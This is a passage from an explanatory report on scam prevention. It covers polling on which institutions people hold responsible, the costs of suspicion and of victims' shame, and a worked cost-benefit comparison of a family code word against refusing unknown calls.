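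Older people expect more from institutions. In the same AP-NORC poll, 77% of adults aged 60 and over said banks had this much responsibility, compared with 55% of those under 30. For the federal government, the figures were 67% and 50%.

People do not necessarily trust the organisations they hold responsible. Only 6% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in social media companies to help someone who reports a scam, compared with 24% for federal law enforcement and 47% for banks.

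People who want institutions to act against scams can also want to learn about scams themselves. Members of a community group in *Friend or Foe?* (2025) overwhelmingly held government, police and fraud protection bodies responsible for stopping scams, and they were also keen to build their own skills so that they could help when someone was targeted.

### What suspicion costs

*AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) reports that 82% of 1,614 American adults had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. The figure comes from Truecaller, which makes a caller identification app and so benefits from fear of unknown callers. It includes anyone who ignored even one important call or text, so it doesn't show how often people did this. The sample may also be unusual, because about 25% said they had lost money to a scam in the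 past year, four times the share in Gallup's survey.

Independent evidence confirms that people screen their calls, but doesn't show how many important ones they miss. In both AARP's survey and the experiment near Chicago that used a fake government agency, most people didn't answer unknown callers. A real agency calling with urgent news might also get no answer.

Suspicion can also spread to honest businesses. One woman told Gallup that after losing money to a fraudulent social media advertisement, she was afraid to buy the jewellery she had found on Etsy for her daughter's birthday. Training can have a similar effect, as the Indian scam game briefly did.

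Even good advice can be tiring to follow. A young man told Gallup that since a phishing text cost his mother money, she has asked the family about every message that seems to come from a bank. She is doing what the FTC recommends, but he worries about what will happen when he isn't there. Nationally, 25% of adults often worry that someone they care about will lose money to a scam, as do 31% of those who live with an older relative.

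Skidmore, Halkon and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Harms*, surveyed fraud victims who had been in contact with two English police forces. Of the 311 who replied, 51.6% worried about being victimised again, 43.6% had become distrustful of others and 18.9% had withdrawn socially. Only 9.1% of those contacted took part, and people who were badly affected may have been more willing to reply. These effects came from being defrauded, not from hearing a warning, so they are partly a reason to prevent fraud. But they show that greater fear can leave a person worse off even if it also makes them harder to scam.

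Shame can keep victims from reporting. Kathy Stokes, AARP's director of fraud prevention programs, says that language that blames victims and self-blame together weaken the sense that victims deserve justice. Cassandra Cross, the criminologist who interviewed the fraud professionals, thinks even the word "scam" trivialises a serious crime, according to QUT's *Giving a voice to victims of fraud*.

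But shame only partly explains why victims don't report scams. AARP and the FINRA Foundation suggest that it stops many victims, "perhaps most", from reporting, but victims told Gallup that they had reported most of their scams to a bank or another organisation. The most ashamed victims may not have told Gallup either. Most of those who reported nothing doubted that they would get their money back, and 64% doubted that a report would stop future scams. PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price* says that more than a quarter of victims who didn't tell their bank hadn't known they could. Kinder language would do little to help these people unless reporting also became easier and more useful.

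### A code word or no unknown calls?

Missed calls and wasted time can go into the same sum as the losses a precaution prevents. Its net benefit in a year is:

(p × s × L) − T − (n × v)

Here p is the chance of losing money to the scam that year, s is the share of those losses the precaution prevents, and L is the average loss. T is the value of the time the precaution takes, n is the number of genuine contacts it blocks, and v is the average cost of missing one.

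The table compares two precautions for one adult, using illustrative numbers. For unknown calls, the chance and size of a loss come from Gallup, which found that 6% of adults lost money to a scam in 2025, 15% of scams began with a phone call, and the average loss was $5,578. The other numbers are invented.

| | Family code word | Refusing all unknown calls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in a year (p) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.9% |
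| Share prevented (s) | One third | Half |
| Average loss (L) | $15,000 | $5,578 |
| Expected saving | 25 cents | $25 |
| Time (T) | 12.5 cents | $0 |
| Genuine calls missed (n × v) | $0 | 24 × $2 = $48 |
| **Net benefit** | **+12.5 cents** | **−$23** |

The time spent on the code word is valued at five dollars, as assumed earlier, spread over four adults and ten years. The code word's expected saving is tiny because the scam is rare, but its cost is also tiny. Refusing unknown calls prevents a hundred times as much loss, but it costs this person more than it saves.

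That result depends heavily on the cost of a missed call. Refusing calls would be worthwhile if each missed call cost less than about $1.05. A missed call may well cost less than that for a retired man who rarely hears from strangers, but it costs far more for a woman waiting to hear from a hospital or an employer. She could let unknown callers leave a message, then call back on a number she looks up herself. If that cut the cost of each missed call to 50 cents and still prevented half the losses, she would come out $13 ahead.

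Financial losses also understate the harm. Seventy-three percent of people in scammed households told Gallup that the scam had hurt their mental health. If that distress were counted as equal to the money lost, refusing unknown calls would prevent $50 of harm a year, just about enough to cover its cost. The code word would look better too, particularly because a single loss of $15,000 can do a family more damage than thirty losses of $500.
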